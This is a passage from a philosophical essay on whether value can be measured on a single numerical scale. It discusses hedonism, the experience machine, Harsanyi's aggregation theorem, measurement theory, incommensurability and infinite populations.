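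A hedonist's reply depends on what she thinks goodness is. She may be a non-naturalist, who holds that goodness is a further property beyond every descriptive fact, including facts about feelings. In that case, being aware of a feeling isn't enough to make someone aware that it is good. Carlsmith asks us to suppose that this further property belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure. Pleasure would feel the same as it does now, and people would still believe it was good. The hedonist could claim that people also have an ability to detect goodness itself. But other realists could then say that people detect the wrongness of a betrayal with the same ability, and pleasure would lose its special position.

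Hewitt and Sinhababu are naturalists, who think that goodness is part of the natural world. If goodness is the same thing as pleasure, anyone who is aware of pleasure is aware of goodness. Carlsmith accepts this inference, but he points out that introspection gives no reason to believe that goodness is pleasure. Hewitt supports this claim with a theory of how people acquire the concept of goodness, and nobody can check that theory by introspection.

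Sinhababu has since offered a different argument that pleasure is goodness, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*. He defines a good event as one that should please every possible being who has feelings about the world. He thinks feelings such as hope represent things, as perceptions do, and that the feelings one should have are the accurate ones. On his view, a feeling is accurate when it resembles what it represents, as a picture is. Empathy, for example, is accurate when it matches what the other person feels. Hope is pleasant, so he concludes that it is accurate when its object is pleasure.

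This argument doesn't need introspection to reveal goodness, but it relies on an unusual idea of what makes hope accurate. A scientist who hopes that her theory is true doesn't seem to misrepresent anything, even though her hope is pleasant and the theory's truth is not. Sinhababu could say that the scientist ought to hope only for the pleasure the theory will bring, but people who doubt hedonism are unlikely to agree, because they think things other than pleasure are worth hoping for.

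It is still hard to doubt that agony is bad, and Carlsmith calls convictions about pain unusually strong. But a strong conviction is still a moral intuition, and the argument for a single scale requires it to be a different and better kind of knowledge. If it is only the strongest intuition, weaker ones can still count for something.

### Is pleasure the only good?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known case against hedonism. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

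Hedonists often reply that this reaction is biased, because people prefer what they already have and plugging in means leaving everything they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could return to their real lives. When he gave no details about those lives, the students split roughly evenly between staying and leaving. When he said that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay.

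De Brigard's results suggest that attachment to one's present life explains a good part of the usual refusal, but they don't show that people care only about experience. About half the students were willing to leave a familiar life for an unknown one because it was real, although some may also have expected it to be more pleasant.

Carlsmith gives a version in which someone else makes the choice. Phoebe is a physicist who loves her family and has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. He leaves a lifelike android in her place so her family won't notice. Phoebe now has somewhat more pleasure, but she is surrounded by simulated people and believes false theories about physics. Wendell, who sees this from across the street, thinks Allan has done something terribly wrong, because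 Phoebe's life was hers and she had refused.

A hedonist can explain much of Wendell's reaction. In practice, overriding people's wishes for their own good usually makes them miserable, so a strong aversion to doing so is useful. The bias towards one's present life may also play a part, since Allan took Phoebe out of hers. But suppose that Phoebe grew up in the machine, discovers the truth and begs to leave, and that Allan keeps her in because she will enjoy life more there. The bias towards one's present life would now count in favour of leaving her there, yet many people would still think that he should let her out.

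Sinhababu would answer that Wendell's intuition comes from a source with a bad record. But even if every intuition about autonomy, knowledge and friendship is unreliable, these things may still have value. In another essay, *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu concludes more cautiously that we should doubt other moral facts rather than reject them. This fits his evidence better but gives less support to the scale. If there may be goods that nobody can reliably detect, a total of pleasure minus pain might leave out much of the value in the world.

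Wendell could put autonomy on the same scale as pleasure, but he would then need the correct answer to how much pleasure a given amount of autonomy is worth, and he can't get that answer from a feeling that all pleasures share.

Lukas Gloor, a critic of moral realism, objects that people can reject hedonism without making any mistake that a hedonist could point to. He separates two claims that people might make by saying "pleasure is good". The first is that pleasure is not objectionable in itself and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that it is a mistake not to value every pleasure, that only pleasant experiences are worth having for their own sake, and that more pleasure is always better. Gloor thinks that attending to a pleasant feeling supports only the first claim, because the second is about how to treat pleasure throughout one's life.

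Gloor says he wouldn't be motivated to make a great effort for his own sake, even if it would let him live happily for millions of years. He would rather have a short and easy life. He doesn't attribute this to laziness, because he does work hard for other people. He also doesn't think that pleasure feels different to hedonists.

Hedonists can fairly reply that a person's priorities may be wrong even if he has reasoned carefully. Realists say this about every moral question, and Gloor's preferences don't refute them. But his objection is stronger against an argument that relies on introspection. Sinhababu distrusts other moral intuitions because people who rely on them disagree so much. If careful people attend to the same kind of feeling and disagree about whether more of it is always better, he has the same reason to distrust introspection on that question. He can avoid this problem by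 saying that introspection shows only that pleasure is good, but then he needs other support for the claim that more is always better.

### From one person's pain to the world's

Suppose the argument has succeeded so far, and Ana knows that her own pain is bad. A total for the whole world must also include Ben's pain, and everyone must have a reason to reduce it. A reader who accepts every earlier step may still reject this one, because Ana feels only that her pain is bad for her.

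Sinhababu argues by induction that other people's pleasure is good. Ana finds by introspection that her experiences of sound have volume, and she reasonably assumes that Ben's do too. Likewise, if she finds that her pleasure is good, she should expect his to be good. But an egoist, who thinks that each person has reason to care only about his or her own good, can accept this induction. If Ana's pain gives her a reason to stop it, she should expect Ben's pain to give Ben a reason to stop it. She can conclude that Ben's pain also gives her a reason only if she already knew that her own pain was bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to stop it.

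Hewitt claims that Ana did know this. She thinks people in pain feel that it ought not to be happening, so that anyone who could help ought to, other things being equal, and not merely that they themselves have a reason to get rid of it. She adds that the feeling is perfectly simple and doesn't refer to any particular person. What anyone should do about the pain depends on who can affect it, and Ben's doctor may be better able to stop his pain than Ben is.

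Hewitt concedes that introspection won't settle this, since people report different things and their theories may influence what they find. The simplicity of the feeling doesn't settle it either, because a feeling with no reference to Ana also has none to everybody else, which leaves open whose reasons it provides.

Her other argument draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing his cells, a few at a time, with copies of Greta Garbo's. With no cells replaced the patient is Parfit, and with all of them replaced he is not, but no single cell makes the difference. Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists in connections of memory, character and body, which come in degrees. Hewitt argues that these connections are too superficial to determine whose pain matters to whom. She thinks Ana has no more reason to discount Ben's pain because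 he doesn't share her memories than because he wears a different coloured shirt.

This makes ordinary egoism look less natural, because the person Ana will be in forty years is someone she is only partly connected to. But someone might respond by narrowing Ana's concern instead of widening it. Carlsmith mentions a form of egoism on which a person at any given moment should care only about the pleasure of that moment. The view is bleak and few people hold it, but Parfit's account of identity doesn't rule it out.

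In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer ask why someone like Ana should trust her egoism, a view that Sidgwick never managed to refute. They hold that an intuition deserves trust if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree with it, and if no plausible evolutionary or similar explanation shows why people would hold it whether or not it was true.

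De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that egoism fails the third test because creatures that looked after themselves left more descendants, and that favouring one's own children fails for the same reason. But evolution is unlikely to have favoured people who cared as much about distant strangers as about themselves. They therefore think that we grasp the principle of impartial benevolence by reason, much as we grasp higher mathematics, which also did not help our ancestors survive. They conclude that impartial benevolence survives evolutionary debunking and that egoism does not. On the separate question of what is good for people, they lean towards hedonism.

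Guy Kahane objected in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the same test threatens the belief that pain is bad. Evolution favoured creatures that treated their own pain as something to avoid. If an evolutionary explanation discredits egoism, it seems to discredit this belief too. Impartial benevolence would then require people to promote everyone's good, but they would have no reason to think that relief from pain is part of it. If an evolutionary explanation does not discredit the belief that pain is bad, perhaps it does not discredit egoism either.

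De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people know pain is bad by feeling it, whatever role evolution played. Their argument can then be combined with Hewitt's and Sinhababu's, so that introspection would show that pain is bad and reason would show that everybody's pain counts. The combination is more plausible than either part alone. However, it bases impartiality on a moral intuition, the kind of source Sinhababu told us to distrust. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are less sceptical and can accept this, but then they can't dismiss Wendell's intuition just because it is an intuition, and have to compare it with their own.

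A person can refuse the step without being selfish. Ana may be certain that she ought to help Ben when he is in pain, but think that she owes this to him, not that his pain adds to a quantity of badness in the world that she has a duty to reduce.

### From many feelings to one total

Hewitt also argues that felt goodness can be added up, on the grounds that it is a concrete thing and concrete things add up. If there is a penny at each of the four corners of a table, there are at least four pennies on the table, and each counts as a whole penny regardless of how many others there are. Other utilitarians, such as Sidgwick and Hare, instead defend their view by appeal to a principle, and someone could always propose a different principle that gives some weight to equality.

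She contrasts pleasure with pizza. Pizza is valuable because it satisfies hunger and gives enjoyment, and a fifth slice is worth less than the first because it does little of either. Pleasure is valuable for its own sake. An extra hour of it feels just as good however much pleasure other people are having, so she concludes that it must add just as much value to the world.

Moore could accept that a good thing keeps its own value whatever surrounds it, and still hold that the whole has some further value by his principle of organic unity. Hewitt replies that nobody has good grounds for believing in it. Her case for adding up values therefore depends on the earlier claim that only feelings have a secure claim to value. Anyone who gives some weight to Wendell's intuition about Phoebe can also give some to the intuition that an equal spread of happiness is better than an unequal one.

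Also, not all features of concrete things add up. If someone pours a litre of water at 40 degrees into another litre at 40 degrees, she has two litres, still at 40 degrees. Hewitt can say that intensity of pleasure is like temperature and that total pleasure is like heat, which does add. This is reasonable, but it is a further claim about pleasure that doesn't follow from the fact that pleasures are real and each of them is good.

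Adding also requires exact quantities. Suppose a concert gives someone twice as much pleasure per minute as a walk, but the walk lasts three times as long. The walk contains more pleasure, by 3 units to 2. If the concert is instead ten times as pleasant per minute, it contains more, by 10 units to 3. Hewitt admits that people often can't tell whether one pleasure is closer to twice or ten times as intense as another, even when both are their own. But she insists that there is an exact answer, because having an experience and comparing it with another are different abilities.

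She may be right that there is an exact answer. But the argument started from introspection, which was supposed to provide uniquely secure knowledge, and introspection doesn't provide the numbers. It might show that a toothache is bad and worse than an itch, but not how many itches would be equally bad.

Comparing two people's pains adds another difficulty, because Ana has never felt Ben's toothache. Hewitt would compare the pains by the two people's reports, behaviour and brain activity, because human bodies are much alike. These are sensible ways to estimate the ratio between the two pains, if there is one. Someone could agree that both toothaches are bad, and that the world is worse for containing both, and still doubt that either is an exact multiple of the other.

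## What must be true of value for one number to measure it?

Hewitt insisted that pleasures have exact sizes even when nobody can tell what they are. She could be right, since trees had exact heights before anyone could measure them. But numbers can measure heights only because heights meet certain conditions. Of any two trees, one is taller or they are equally tall, and enough short poles laid end to end will be longer than the tallest tree is high. If value doesn't meet similar conditions, no number can measure it, however real it is. The conditions are weakest for numbers that only rank outcomes, stronger for numbers that also measure the gaps between outcomes, and strongest for a sum of welfare.

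### Numbers that rank

Numbers can represent a ranking only if it is complete, which means that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. This is because of any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. The ranking must also be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Circular rankings like Peterson's are not transitive, so numbers can't represent them.

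Few philosophers doubt transitivity, but Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin do, because of examples like this. Two years of severe pain seem worse than one year of slightly more severe pain, and four years of slightly milder pain seem worse again. If one keeps doubling the time and easing the pain, one reaches a mild ache lasting an immense time, and many people find the original year of agony worse than that. Most philosophers conclude that one of these judgements is mistaken, because "worse than" seems as plainly transitive as "shorter than", and a defender of the single scale has to agree with them.

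If a ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, and the outcomes can be listed, even in an endless list, then numbers can always represent the ranking. One method is to give the first outcome on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and let each outcome's number be the total weight of everything worse than it. If A is better than B, then A's total includes the weight of B and, by transitivity, of everything worse than B, so A gets the higher number.

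When goods vary continuously, a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes can lack a numerical measure. The economist Gerard Debreu discussed the standard example in 1954. Suppose outcomes differ only in their amounts of dignity and pleasure, each of which can be any real number, and dignity always takes priority. An outcome (d, p) is then better than (e, q) if d is greater than e, or if d equals e and p is greater than q. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. No function can assign a real number to each outcome so that better outcomes always get higher numbers.

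1. For each amount of dignity d, the outcome (d, 1) is better than (d, 0), so v(d, 1) is greater than v(d, 0).
2. Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction. Choose one between v(d, 0) and v(d, 1), and call it f(d).
3. If e is greater than d, then (e, 0) is better than (d, 1). So f(e) > v(e, 0) > v(d, 1) > f(d), and different amounts of dignity always get different fractions.
4. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But Georg Cantor proved that one can list all the fractions and can't list all the real numbers. So v doesn't exist.

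Debreu proved that numbers can represent the ranking if it is also continuous, at least when outcomes are points in ordinary space. Continuity means that if a series of outcomes approaches A, and each is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as B, and likewise for "at most as good". The dictionary ordering is not continuous. The outcomes (1, 0), (1/2, 0), (1/3, 0) and so on are all better than (0, 1), because each has a little more dignity, but they approach (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

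A single number can sometimes represent one good as infinitely more important than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two such relations, which James Griffin distinguished. One good "trumps" another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than every amount of the second. There is "discontinuity" if enough of the first is worth more than every amount of the second. Suppose dignity (d) comes in whole units and pleasure (p) is never negative. Then ranking outcomes by d + p/(1 + p) makes dignity trump pleasure, because pleasure always adds less than one point. If dignity varies continuously, the same formula gives discontinuity, since one whole unit of dignity outranks every amount of pleasure but a tenth of a unit doesn't.

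These numbers exist, but they aren't plain sums, because each unit of pleasure adds less than the one before. The first adds 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. If every unit added the same amount, enough pleasure would outweigh any loss of dignity. So someone who agrees with Kant that dignity has no price can sometimes accept one number for each outcome, but not one reached by adding up goods at fixed rates.

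### Numbers that measure gaps

Numbers that only rank things cannot be meaningfully added. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness. Diamond scores 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2, but diamond is not in any sense as hard as topaz and gypsum together.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure the gaps between outcomes, and not just their order, by ranking gambles as well as certainties. Suppose Ana has had an accident. The best result for her is full recovery, which gets 1, and the worst is remaining bedridden, which gets 0. If walking with a stick is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of full recovery and a 40 per cent chance of remaining bedridden, it gets 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if the ranking of gambles meets four conditions, the expected utility calculated from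 such numbers ranks every gamble correctly. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must also meet the following two conditions.

- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A with C otherwise is better than the same chance of B with C otherwise.

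Continuity for gambles rules out some goods of infinite importance that Debreu's condition allows. If no gain in pleasure could justify even a tiny risk to someone's dignity, then a gamble that offers more pleasure is worse than no gamble, even if the risk of losing dignity is one in a billion or smaller. This violates continuity, even if dignity comes in whole units and one number can therefore rank the outcomes themselves. Defenders of continuity point out that people cross a road to buy a newspaper, at some small risk to their lives, and nobody thinks them unreasonable.

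The choice of 0 and 1 for Ana's worst and best results was arbitrary. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show that choosing different endpoints multiplies every number by a positive constant and then adds another constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But the gap from 10°C to 30°C is twice the gap from 10°C to 20°C on both scales. The theorem likewise gives ratios between gaps in utility, with no natural zero or unit.

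### Harsanyi's sum

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered little argument for adding up people's welfare rather than combining it in some other way. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seemed to supply such an argument. He stated it in terms of preferences, but philosophers often restate it in terms of what is good for people.

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
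2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall meets them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The third premise is called "ex ante Pareto" because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. If all three premises are true and the population is fixed, then we can choose a utility scale for each person so that the overall ranking of prospects always follows the sum of people's expected utilities.

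None of the premises mentions addition. To see where it comes from, suppose that Ben was hurt in the same accident as Ana, and that full recovery and remaining bedridden are also the best and worst results for him. A treatment would leave Ana walking with a stick, which has a utility of 0.6 for her, and Ben with a weak arm, which has a utility of 0.5 for him. Let the overall value be 1 if both recover fully, 0 if both remain bedridden, and x if both get the treatment. Now compare two coin tosses.

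| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | Ana walks with a stick, Ben has a weak arm | Both are bedridden |
| Split toss | Ana walks with a stick, Ben is bedridden | Ana is bedridden, Ben has a weak arm |

In both tosses, Ana has an even chance of walking with a stick and Ben has an even chance of a weak arm, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good overall. The value of the shared toss is half of x. Let w be the value of Ana recovering while Ben is bedridden, and v the value of Ben recovering while Ana is bedridden. If Ben is bedridden whatever happens, only Ana's prospects differ, and for her the stick is as good as a 60 per cent chance of recovery. So the split toss's result on heads has an overall value of 0.6w. By the same reasoning, its result on tails has a value of 0.5v. The value of the split toss is therefore half of 0.6w + 0.5v, and since the two tosses are equally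 good, x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

That is already a weighted sum. If recovery is as good for Ben as for Ana, being bedridden is as bad, and it doesn't matter who gets which outcome, then w and v are equal. They also add up to 1, because the same reasoning applies when both recover. So each is 0.5 and x is 0.55. A treatment with utilities of 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben would be worse, with a score of 0.5. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the addition comes from the rules of probability, and the third premise extends it from gambles to people.

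### The fair coin

Egalitarians have reason to doubt that the two tosses are equally good. After the shared toss, Ana and Ben are about equally well off, whichever way the coin lands. After the split toss, one of them walks or works while the other can't leave bed. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer the shared toss, even though it is no better for either of them, and so reject the third premise.

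In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection, about fairness in people's chances. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally. He can give it to Ana, or he can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people think he should toss the coin, because then Ben has a chance. But if Ana's getting the kidney and Ben's getting it both have an overall value of m, the toss has a value of ½m + ½m = m, which is no better than giving it straight to Ana. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to reject the second premise, and in particular independence. Giving the kidney straight to Ana is the same as giving it to her whether the coin lands heads or tails. Independence implies that giving it to Ben on tails instead should make no difference, because that result is equally good.

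A defender of Harsanyi can say that the toss isn't better in itself. Doctors who toss coins can't favour their friends, and losers of a fair toss feel less resentment, so lotteries are usually a good policy. But many people would want the coin tossed even if the doctor had no favourites and Ben would never learn how the doctor decided.

Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Ana's getting the kidney after a fair toss may be a better outcome than her getting it because the doctor picked her. Preferring the toss then doesn't violate independence, because the doctor is no longer choosing among chances of the same outcomes. But like counting the town council's broken promise as part of the outcome, this reply raises the question of whether value is still a sum of welfare. Broome has suggested that unfairness harms the person who suffers it, so it can be included in the sum as a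 loss of welfare for Ben. A hedonist can't agree, because Ben feels no worse if he never finds out.

### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark deny that Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, even if all its premises are true. Utilitarians add up welfare, but the theorem adds up utilities. Broome's example of the person who won't gamble an hour of philosophy for a chance at two showed that welfare and utility can differ.

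Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of welfare each with one in which one person has 10 and the other none. Total welfare is the same in both, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second. The theorem then leads to a version of the priority view rather than to utilitarianism. Given its premises, it does establish a link between risk and inequality. If it is good for people to be cautious in gambles with their own welfare, the overall ranking favours equal shares to the same degree.

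Harsanyi's defenders can close the gap with what Broome calls "Bernoulli's hypothesis", which holds that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. This would make utility proportional to welfare, apart from the choice of zero. But it also means that a coin toss between 100 units of welfare and none is as good for Ana as 50 units for certain, and most people would take the 50. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support for the hypothesis. Given impartiality, Harsanyi's theorem implies that one attitude to risk is correct for everybody, and they suggest that risk neutrality stands out for its symmetry. This support is rather weak, because someone who thinks prudence requires caution can just as well recommend the same degree of caution to everybody.

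In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves gives a more radical defence. Sen assumed that there were facts about the size of gaps in welfare, which he knew by introspection, and complained that Harsanyi had measured something else. Harsanyi couldn't see what else there was to measure, and called Sen's way of talking a "camouflage operation". Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to any particular quantity. Similarly, a box that is "twice the size" of another might have sides twice as long or hold twice as much. If she is right, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", and Harsanyi gave an exact meaning to a word that lacked one rather than confusing utility with welfare.

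There are rival ways to measure amounts of welfare. One method counts a state as half as good as another if two years of it are worth one year of the other. Another measures pleasure by the number of just-noticeable steps it takes to reach it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue that these steps also provide a common unit for comparing different people's utilities, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. The methods can disagree. If just-noticeable steps are the common unit, someone who notices finer differences gains more welfare from the same rise in income.

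Greaves's defence suits a utilitarian better than a realist about the single scale. The realist can still say that some prospects are objectively better for Ana than others, and some objectively better overall. But if people decide what counts as twice as much welfare, utilitarianism and the priority view may be two descriptions of the same ranking. The claim that value is the plain sum of welfare would then be true partly because of how people chose to use the word "welfare". If Sen is right and gaps in welfare have sizes that don't depend on what people decide, the claim is substantive, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prove it without Bernoulli's hypothesis.

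### Laying lives end to end

A sum of welfare also needs a zero, although its position doesn't matter when the same people exist whatever happens. In the choice between the clinic and the reservoir, taking 3 from everyone's score lowers both totals by 9 and leaves the reservoir one point ahead. But suppose the council must choose between a future with only Ana and Ben, at 5 each, and one with Ana at 5, Ben at 4 and Cleo at 2. The totals are 10 and 11. Taking 3 from every score changes them to 4 and 2, so the smaller population now has the larger total. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent welfare equally well before and after the subtraction, so they can't determine which future has the larger sum.

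Nebel argues that choosing a level of welfare and calling it zero isn't enough to make welfare levels additive. Calling the freezing point of water zero degrees didn't make temperatures additive either. Addition needs a natural way to combine the things being measured. Length has one, because laying two rods end to end makes a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. This works because "at least as long as" is complete and transitive, the grouping of the rods makes no difference, adding the same rod to two others never changes which is longer, and enough copies of a short rod will together be longer than any long one. Nebel asks what would correspond to laying rods end to end for welfare, and finds a problem with every answer he considers.

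One possible way to add Ana's welfare to Ben's is to join stretches of life. The sum would be the value of a single long life that has a stretch as good as the whole of Ana's, followed by a stretch as good as the whole of Ben's. This suits someone like Hewitt, who thinks pleasures are like pennies. But it requires that the order of the stretches doesn't matter, so a life that starts badly and ends well can be no better than the same life in reverse. It also requires that years of work towards becoming an astronaut add the same value whether or not the person ever flies.

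Another possibility is to combine whole lives into a population. Some property of the population must then increase as we add lives. If that property is the population's goodness, then welfare adds up only if a population's goodness is the total of the goodness in its lives. Egalitarians deny this, and the sum of welfare was supposed to help prove it. The property could instead be the amount of welfare that the population "contains", but this comes close to assuming that sums of welfare exist. A set of paintings doesn't obviously contain an amount of beauty beyond how beautiful each painting is.

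We could also imagine a person living many lives in succession, such as Britney Spears's and then Napoleon's, without remembering the earlier ones, though it isn't clear that this is possible. It would also mean that anyone with a good life is better off the more times she repeats it, but a person can think her life is good without wanting to live it again.

Nebel's most elaborate proposal combines facts that are good or bad for people in a basic way, such as the fact that someone is happy now. It allows the shape of a life to matter, because the fact that a life improves can be a basic fact. But it works only if, for any collection of such facts about any number of people, a single person could have equally good facts true of her all at once, without those facts affecting one another's value. He thinks nobody should be confident of that, and he draws no conclusion about whether there is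 a sum of welfare.

In *Ethics without numbers* (2023), Nebel points out that welfare levels aren't numbers. If they were, it would make sense to ask whether Ana's welfare is greater than her height. Economists usually start from lists of numbers, one for each person, and Sen noticed that these lists don't distinguish a change in welfare from a change of unit. If every number on the list doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or the unit may be half as large. A change of unit can't affect which outcome is better, but a real change in welfare might.

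Under another version of the priority view, which uses the formula 1 − e^(−welfare), doubling everyone's welfare can change which outcome is better. Suppose the unit is one year of good life. If Ana and Ben can have 1 unit each, or 4 and ½, the formula gives totals of about 1.26 and 1.38, so the unequal outcome is better. If everyone has twice as much welfare in both outcomes, the totals are about 1.73 and 1.63, so the equal outcome is better. Economists who treat a real doubling of welfare like a change of unit have to rule this view out, but Nebel's approach distinguishes the two and allows it. A utilitarian ranks the outcomes the same way before and after the doubling. For a realist, it follows that "17 utility points" can only be shorthand for facts, if there are any, about how one outcome's value compares with another's and with zero.

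### Options that are hard to compare

All of this assumed that outcomes are comparable. The best-known argument against complete comparability is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz, among others, put forward. Suppose Cleo can become an architect or a philosopher, and neither career seems better for her than the other. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the architects then raise their offer by £100 a year. That makes architecture slightly better, but it still doesn't seem better than philosophy. So the careers weren't equally good, and the ranking isn't complete.

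Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have applied "incommensurable" to various loosely related ideas. If Cleo's two careers are incommensurable in the sense used here, numbers cannot represent how they compare, even if the numbers are only meant to rank them, as *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out.

Raz thought some incommensurability is part of what it is to value certain things. Many people would be indignant if somebody offered them money to leave a spouse for a month, and their objection would be to the offer itself, not the amount. On Raz's view, someone who thinks friendship has a price in money isn't fully capable of being a friend. But this may show only that friends shouldn't think about such prices. People do move abroad for better jobs and see their friends less, and weighing the job against the friendships needn't make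 them bad friends.

Defenders of the single scale often answer the small-improvement argument by appealing to ignorance. Perhaps one career is better for Cleo by a large margin and she doesn't know which, so a rise of £100 wouldn't settle the matter for her. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, replies with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea doesn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

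Chang thinks such things are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her main argument starts by comparing Mozart with a very bad sculptor. Mozart was clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Such a small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But the small-improvement argument suggests that neither was more creative and that they weren't equal, so some other relation must hold between them.

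The main worry about this argument, reflected in the title of Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014), is that small steps could lead from comparable sculptors to incomparable ones, just as many grains make a heap even though no single grain turns a non-heap into one. Parity would not help the single scale in any case, because a number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

Broome thinks hard comparisons are vague. In a line of sculptors from worst to best, those at one end were less creative than Mozart and those at the other were more creative. He argues that in a zone between them, it is neither true nor false that the sculptor was more creative, just as it is neither true nor false that some men are bald. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that Mozart was more creative than a sculptor, but not false that the sculptor was more creative than Mozart, then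 the sculptor was more creative. The edges of the zone are surely vague. If Mozart and the sculptors in the middle were incommensurable, the principle would apply to some sculptors near the edge and make them clear cases instead of borderline ones. So Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes this argument and describes a model in which incommensurability and vagueness can exist together.

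Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument about careers doesn't let us distinguish incomparability from vagueness of this sort. That seems right, and it weakens the case against completeness. But vagueness only modestly helps a realist who wants one correct scale. If nothing makes it true that the clinic is better than the reservoir, or worse, or equally good, then nothing makes any particular pair of scores the correct one. She would do better to hold, as Nebel does, that completeness is true, and to accept that there are some comparisons no one can make.

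### Without one number

A realist who doubts that one number can measure value can still hold that some outcomes are better than others, whatever anyone thinks, and that some pairs are incommensurable. She can represent this partial ranking with a set of scales. One outcome is better than another if it scores higher on every scale, and the two are incommensurable if each scores higher on at least one.

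Suppose the clinic would provide 10 units of pain relief and the reservoir 12 units of learning. A unit of learning is worth between half a unit and one unit of relief, and no rate in this range is more correct than any other.

| | Learning worth ½ | Learning worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic (10 relief) | 10 | 10 |
| Reservoir (12 learning) | 6 | 12 |
| Better reservoir (13 learning) | 6.5 | 13 |
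| Library (8 learning) | 4 | 8 |

The clinic and the reservoir are incommensurable, and they would remain so if the reservoir were slightly better, as in the small-improvement argument. But the library is worse than either, so we can still compare some different kinds of good even if no single number measures them all.

Another option is a vector, a list of numbers with one for each kind of value. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel compare goodness to democracy, which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and more. On many pluralist views, an outcome's goodness similarly depends on several things, including welfare. If one outcome is better than another only when it is better in some respect and worse in none, most pairs will be incommensurable. If the respects have a strict order of priority, as dignity and pleasure had in Debreu's example,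 every pair is comparable, but the ranking still may not fit on one scale.

Without a single scale, a realist mostly loses guidance. A council that must choose between the clinic and the reservoir has no best option, and may presumably choose either. If it plans the better reservoir, switches to the clinic, and later switches to the ordinary reservoir, neither switch is to a worse option, but it ends up with a worse reservoir than it first planned. To avoid this, it has to take its past choices into account, which someone who maximises a single number never needs to do.

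Nebel (2019) argues that if some levels of welfare are incommensurable, the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone conflicts with even minimal impartial concern for people's good. Suppose Ana is an architect, Ben is a philosopher, and their lives are incommensurable. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the outcome would be just as good if they swapped lives, and better if each of the swapped lives were also slightly improved. But Ana's improved life as a philosopher would not be better for her than her life as an architect, and Ben's improved life as an architect would not be better for him either. So the outcome would be better without being better for anyone.

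### Infinitely many people

A sum also fails to measure value if the world contains infinitely many people. The total is infinite whether everyone has 1 unit of welfare or 2, even though the second world is better for everyone. Curing one person's toothache adds nothing to an infinite total. If infinitely many lives are good and infinitely many are bad, there may be no total, because the result can depend on the order in which one adds them.

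Ranking worlds with infinitely many people directly, without adding up their welfare, brings other parts of the single-scale view into conflict. Suppose the people are numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and everyone with a number above 0 has 1 unit of welfare while everyone else has none. Now give person 0 a unit as well. This is better for one person and worse for nobody, so the new world should be better. But giving each person the welfare level of the next person up would produce the same world. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the two worlds are equally good.

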